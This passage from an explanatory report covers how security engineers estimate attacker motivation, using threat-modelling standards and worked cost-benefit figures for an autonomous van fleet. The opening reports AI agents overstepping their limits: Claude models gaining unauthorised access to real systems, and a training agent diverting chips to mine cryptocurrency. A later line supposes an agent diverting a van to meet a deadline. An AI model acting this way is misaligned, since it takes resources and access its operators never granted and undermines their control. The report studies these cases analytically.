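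Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, and in each the model had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and testing, and found no other case as serious.

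That suggests such incidents are rare, but it doesn't give a reliable rate, because many of the transcripts came from systems that couldn't reach the internet. Of the 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for a second check, which Claude did. Anthropic's first, smaller search had missed one of the four cases.

### The training agent that mined cryptocurrency

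The incident that looks most like asset-seeking appears in *Let It Flow*, a technical report published at the end of 2025 by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team was training an AI agent called ROME to write software and carry out other tasks with computer tools. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. During training, the agent diverted some of the team's computer chips to mining cryptocurrency. It had not been instructed to do this, and its tasks didn't require it. The team learned of the problem from security alerts, which recurred across several training runs.

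Cryptocurrency had no apparent use in the agent's tasks, unlike the Medicare files or the accounts in the AISI test. Mining it also took computing power away from training, which fits the pattern of giving up progress on a task to acquire something else. The team called the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training an agent to use tools.

Instructions for mining cryptocurrency are common online because criminals so often install miners on other people's servers. An agent trying out commands it had learned from such text could start a miner without any plan for the proceeds. The team's brief account omits how much the agent mined, who could spend the coins and whether the agent ever tried to use them, so it doesn't establish that the agent was seeking money.

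The theory predicts that an asset-seeking system would take resources in order to use them later, and nobody has shown that ROME did. Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent a simple task in a simulated network that also contained an unguarded wallet and idle chips. They could leave the agent running after it finished the task and see whether it then took the wallet or the chips, since an agent that only exceeds its limits to complete a task would have no reason to do so.

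## Estimating attacker motivation in a threat model

A company that runs autonomous vehicles has to decide which attackers to prepare for before any of them attacks, and engineers do this by threat modelling. The established methods are mostly good at identifying what an attacker could do, but they vary much more in how they account for an attacker's motivation.

| Method | Main use | Treatment of motive |
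|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Software design | Left out |
| Attack trees | Any system | Assumed |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Road vehicles | Assumed, with a score for effort |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial systems | Described in words, together with skill and resources |
| NIST SP 800-30 | Organisations and their computer systems | Scored as intent and targeting |

### Methods that start from the system

STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is a checklist of six threats: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst checks which of them apply to each part of a system. In a fleet of delivery vans, a forged command would be spoofing, a changed address tampering, and a halted fleet denial of service. The checklist doesn't cover who would do these things or why, so it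 helps engineers find threats but not rank them.

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the possible ways of reaching it underneath. Suppose the goal is to stop a fleet of vans. A gang could break into the control service for $40,000, or bribe an employee for $30,000 and write a malicious update for $25,000. The analyst adds the costs of steps that all have to succeed, which makes the second route $55,000, and then picks the cheapest route, the $40,000 break-in. This is a good way to estimate the cost of an attack, but the analyst has to assume from the start that somebody wants to achieve the goal.

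### Scoring effort for vehicles

The car industry's main security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, treats risk as a combination of an attack's impact and its feasibility. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that feasibility runs from high, for attacks that take little effort, to very low. In the most common approach, analysts add up scores for five factors: the time an attack takes and the expertise, knowledge of the component, window of opportunity and equipment it requires.

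With the example values in the standard's annex, an attack that takes an expert (6 points) a month (4), using confidential information (7), easy access (1) and ordinary equipment (0), scores 18, which is medium feasibility. If someone published the confidential information, the score would drop to 11, which is high feasibility. The score would be the same whether the attack brought in $200 or $2 million.

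ISO/SAE (2021) describes the attackers only as "abstract adversarial actors with malicious intent". According to *Attack Feasibility*, a guide from the risk-assessment software vendor itemis, this is because "attackers don't roll dice". A motivated attacker will carry out a step as soon as they have the resources for it, so engineers should rate the resources it requires.

There is a good argument for this approach when lives are at stake. A car may stay on the road for 15 years, and attackers can gain a motive much faster than a carmaker can redesign the brakes. But the approach is a poor guide to which attacks will happen first. No criminal is known to have copied the 2015 Jeep attack, apparently because there was little money in it.

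The impact rating doesn't indicate an attacker's motivation, because it measures harm to road users, including vehicle owners, rather than the attacker's gain. The ISO/SAE standard also excludes back-end servers, where a ransom gang would probably attack a fleet, so a manufacturer that followed only this standard could miss the most profitable target. A United Nations regulation on vehicle security does cover threats to those servers, according to Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars*.

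### When the owner is the attacker

*PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) argues that the standard's fixed weights give misleading results when vehicle owners attack their own vehicles. One of the standard's simpler approaches rates remote attacks as high in feasibility and physical attacks as low. That makes sense for strangers, but an owner who wants a more powerful engine has the vehicle at home and can take as long as they like. Illegal engine reprogramming therefore gets a low feasibility rating even though it is common.

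The researchers adjust the weights according to how much attention each kind of tampering gets on Twitter. When they limited the search to recent posts, the most feasible attack route changed from opening up the hardware to plugging into the diagnostic port. Posts are a rough measure of motive, since people may talk about tampering without doing it. The researchers also acknowledge that attackers could post false messages to distort the results.

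They also estimate motive in money. Their example is a device that disables the filter on an excavator's diesel exhaust. They estimate that 1,406 owners in Europe might buy one each year at €360, a market of €506,160. Each sale brings in €310 after the cost of making and fitting the device, and three sellers share the market. The most that each seller could spend on development without losing money is:

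**maximum investment = buyers × profit per sale ÷ number of sellers = 1,406 × €310 ÷ 3 ≈ €145,286**

Oberti and colleagues conclude that the filter's protection should withstand an attacker who invests that much. The figure depends heavily on the number of sellers, and a single seller with the whole market could spend €435,860. A higher figure means that sellers can afford to try harder, but they treat it as a sign that the attack is less feasible. Their paper is still a rare attempt to work out what an attack is worth to the people behind it, and the method would apply equally well to the wiring devices that car thieves buy.

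### Levels of attacker in industrial security

IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, has four security levels, each meant to stop a more dangerous attacker than the last. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* summarises the levels by the attacker's skills, motivation, means and resources. Level 1 is meant to protect against people who make mistakes, and level 4 against highly motivated states with large teams.

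An analyst can't score motivation separately on a scale where it rises with skill and resources. The man who has spent months throwing eggs at Waymo cars in Denver is highly motivated but needs no technical skill, so he doesn't fit any level well. Neither does a skilled engineer with a mild grudge.

Published guides also disagree about which level criminals belong at. Schneider Electric puts cybercrime at level 2, with low motivation. PLCnext, an industrial automation platform, puts experts who attack for profit at level 3. OT Security Notes (2026) also puts organised crime at level 3, and reserves level 2 for amateurs and disgruntled employees. A robot factory owner worried about ransomware could therefore buy a different level of protection depending on which guide they read.

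At the top level, PLCnext describes governments that pursue their targets regardless of cost. Money may not limit these governments, but the risk of retaliation or of losing access could still deter them.

### Scoring intent

The 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) from NIST, the US standards institute, comes closest to scoring motive directly. Assessors rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting from very low to very high. They use these ratings to judge how likely the adversary is to start an attack, then combine that with an estimate of how likely the attack is to cause harm.

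Attackers who deface a system and don't care who notices rank lowest on the intent scale, while those who hide inside an organisation so they can disrupt it later rank near the top. Targeting ranges from attackers with no particular victim in mind to those who study one organisation's employees and suppliers.

This works well for spies and saboteurs, but less well for thieves. The intent scale mainly measures how much disruption the adversary wants and how carefully they hide, and takes little account of what they would earn. A gang that quietly steals one truckload of copper after another might get a modest score even though its thefts are very profitable. The scores are also coarse, since "moderate" covers 21 to 79 out of 100. NIST doesn't specify an algorithm for combining them.

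Attackers who meet a new defence may wait, add resources, change their method or choose another victim. NIST calls this threat shifting, and the benefit attackers expect influences which response they choose. For example, if a van company secures its control service, a gang that had been attacking that service might break into the company's office computers a month later.

### The dispute over probabilities

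Norway has a standard, NS 5832:2014, for analysing security risks when nobody can calculate a probability, for example because there are no historical data. Norwegian transport researchers used it in 2021 to assess attacks on connected and self-driving vehicles. They argued that probabilities would not be meaningful because such vehicles were not yet in wide use.

One paper describes six scenarios for attacks on cars, ranging from teenagers who take an uncle's car for a joyride to a state that stops every car of one brand through a software update. For each, it considers whether anyone would plausibly want to do it, whether those people would be able to, and whether carmakers would spend too little to prevent it. It finds all six plausible. This method assesses motive separately from ability, but it doesn't show a company which attack to spend money on preventing first.

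The researchers left out probability, though they recognised that doing so can draw too much attention to worst cases. They also left out petty crimes that are frequent but don't threaten the transport system as a whole, and none of their scenarios involves stealing freight, although much of the money is in freight. They still made an estimate of likelihood, without a number, when they concluded that attempts at the two largest attacks would probably be rare because few attackers have the capacity.

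A company that spends $50,000 a year to prevent a $5 million loss is acting as though the loss has at least a 1% chance of happening each year, even if nobody has written that estimate down. Writing it down lets other people challenge it. Unlike the word "plausible", a range such as 0.5% to 10% also shows how uncertain the analyst is.

Analysts can assign a probability to an attack even though attackers don't act at random, because the probability describes what the analyst doesn't know about the attacker. Banks similarly estimate how many borrowers will default, although borrowers don't decide at random whether to repay a loan.

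A better objection is that attackers react to defences, so a probability can be out of date as soon as the company acts on it. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) recommends game theory for this reason. The analyst lists the attacker's and defender's possible actions, estimates what each outcome is worth to each side, and looks for an outcome that neither side could improve for itself by changing only its own action. This accounts for the attacker's reactions, but someone still has to estimate what the attacker wants.

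Errors in rough estimates multiply, so an analyst who could be wrong by a factor of three about each of three numbers could be wrong by a factor of 27 about their product. Analysts can test the whole range by hand or with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random combinations from the ranges and counts how often each result occurs. The estimates are most useful when the same decision is right across most of the range. The Open Group's *O-RT Standard* offers a common vocabulary for such analyses, and NIST (2025) still includes likelihood in its newer draft guidance.

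### A fleet of delivery vans

Suppose a company that runs 2,000 autonomous delivery vans is worried about a thief who might divert one van and sell it, and a ransom gang that might break into the control service. The table uses illustrative figures and the same net-gain formula as before.

| | Thief diverting one van | Gang attacking the control service |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable value (G) | $2,000 | $2 million |
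| Chance of success, including cash-out (p) | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Expected takings (pG) | $800 | $60,000 |
| Cost of the attack (C) | $600 | $40,000 |
| Expected penalty (qF) | $400 | $10,000 |
| **Net gain** | **−$200** | **$10,000** |

The gang has a reason to attack and the thief doesn't, even though the thief is 13 times as likely to succeed. The company could limit mass commands so that an intruder could stop only a few vans and demand no more than $200,000.

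| Situation | Gang's net gain |
|---|---|
| Original figures | $10,000 |
| Cost of the attack halves | $30,000 |
| Limit on mass commands | −$44,000 |
| Both | −$24,000 |

The limit would keep the attack unprofitable even if AI tools or cheaper network access halved the attack's cost. Making the service twice as hard to break into would help less, since the gang would lose $30,000 on an $80,000 attack.

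To estimate how often to expect a profitable attack, the company also needs to know how many gangs could carry it out and how many would try. If five gangs had the skill, each had a 10% chance of trying in any year, and 15% of attempts succeeded, there would be a break-in about once every 13 years. If each break-in cost the company $3 million, the average loss would be $225,000 a year, which is the most the company should pay each year for a defence that stopped them all.

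### The number that changes the ranking

The company can estimate some of these figures better than others. It knows what a day without vans would cost, so it can reasonably guess the largest ransom it would pay. Security testers can tell it roughly what a break-in would cost. It knows much less about the gang's chance of success. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Uncertain figure | Plausible range | Gang's net gain |
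|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 0.5% to 10% | −$40,000 to $150,000 |
| Extractable value (G) | $1.8 million to $2.4 million | $4,000 to $22,000 |
| Cost of the attack (C) | $25,000 to $45,000 | $5,000 to $25,000 |
| Expected penalty (qF) | $5,000 to $15,000 | $5,000 to $15,000 |

The chance of success is the only factor that can by itself turn the gang's profit into a loss. If that chance is below about 2.5%, the gang would do worse than the thief, reversing their ranking.

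The company can narrow that estimate by splitting it into two probabilities. A 3% chance of success, for example, might be a 15% chance that the attacker breaks in multiplied by a 20% chance that the company then pays. There are decent data on how many ransomware victims pay, so most of the uncertainty is about the break-in. If the chance of payment is 20%, the attack stops being profitable when the chance of breaking in falls below 12.5%.

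The company could hire teams of testers to attack the service, but it would need many teams. Even if every team had the same chance of success, 23 would have to fail in a row before the company could be 95% confident that the chance was below 12.5%. Testers may also be more or less capable than a real gang, and they usually have to follow rules that a gang would ignore.

*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (Simon, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) describes two public sources of data on software flaws that can help: the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a particular flaw within the next 30 days, and a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. Severity scores alone are a poor guide to which flaws attackers choose. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System is also a practical answer to the claim that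 nobody can put probabilities on deliberate attacks, although it has far more data on ordinary software than on robots or vans. It estimates the chance that anyone, anywhere, will use a flaw, not the chance that a gang will get into one company's control service.

The company can act without settling the question. With the limit on mass commands in place, the gang would lose an average of $30,000 per attempt even if its chance of success were 10%, and $10,000 if the attack also cost half as much. As long as an intruder can't switch the limit off, the attack loses money across the whole range of estimates.

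### A saboteur who doesn't want money

The same table would be no use for assessing a state that wanted to stop the vans during a crisis, because the answer would depend almost entirely on the dollar value the analyst chose for the disruption. The analyst would do better to write a scenario and test how the company would cope.

For example, suppose a state's hackers get into the control service in March, stay hidden until a military standoff in October, and then order every van to stop at eight on a Monday morning. The company can check whether it would have noticed the intruders before October, how many vans would stop before staff intervened, and whether the stopped vans would block ambulances. The Norwegian researchers suggested giving vehicles a manual switch that overrides the autopilot and making them light enough for four fit adults to then push aside.

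The company can also measure how long recovery would take. If a technician needs half an hour to restart each van, 40 technicians would need 25 hours to restart all 2,000, while 120 would need just over eight. The company can work to reduce this time without knowing how much a foreign government wants to disrupt its deliveries.

A scenario like this can still take too large a share of the budget simply because it is frightening. One safeguard is to start with measures that also work against criminals, such as the limit on mass commands.

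### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to use the asset's value as the attacker's gain. If each van cost $60,000 and the analyst used that figure instead of the $2,000 resale value, the thief's net gain would rise from −$200 to $23,000. The thief would then look more dangerous than the gang, and the company might spend its money on locks instead of securing the control service.

Analysts also tend to look at an attack in isolation, when the attacker has other ways to make money. The $10,000 the gang expects from the vans may not be enough to tempt it. In the figures given earlier, a ransom negotiation with an ordinary company brought in about $66,000 on average, and access to a company's network cost $439. If one purchase of access in five led to a negotiation, the gang would make almost $12,800 per purchase after paying for access but before other costs, and it wouldn't have to learn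 anything about vans. The comparison would change if ordinary companies became harder to extort.

Another common mistake is planning for only one type of attacker. An outsider would lose money on the theft, but an employee with a login to the control service might be able to divert a van at a cost of $100. Even if the expected penalty rose to $600 because there were few suspects, the employee would come out $100 ahead. A teenager might take the van for fun, and an AI agent might divert it to finish a delivery on time, and the resale price wouldn't matter to either. Attackers also don't fit neatly into categories. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, a paper by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart of the American research organisation MITRE, notes that many adversaries show a mixture of levels of capability, intent and targeting.

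Finally, many estimates stay in threat models long after they are out of date. NIST warns that the usefulness of any risk assessment is "bounded in time", and itemis points out that attacks almost always become more feasible as new tools and exploits appear. ISASecure, an industrial security certification body, thinks attackers' motivation has grown too. A van company could review its estimates every six months, and immediately if someone published an exploit for its vans or the fleet grew a lot. If the fleet doubled and the possible ransom rose to $4 million, the gang's net gain would rise from $10,000 to $70,000, even if the company's security stayed the same.

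Revised estimates can also go down. If the chance that the company pays fell from 20% to 15%, the gang's overall chance of success would drop to 2.25%, and it would lose an average of $5,000 per attempt. A company that updated only the cost of attacks would miss this and might keep paying for protection it no longer needed.
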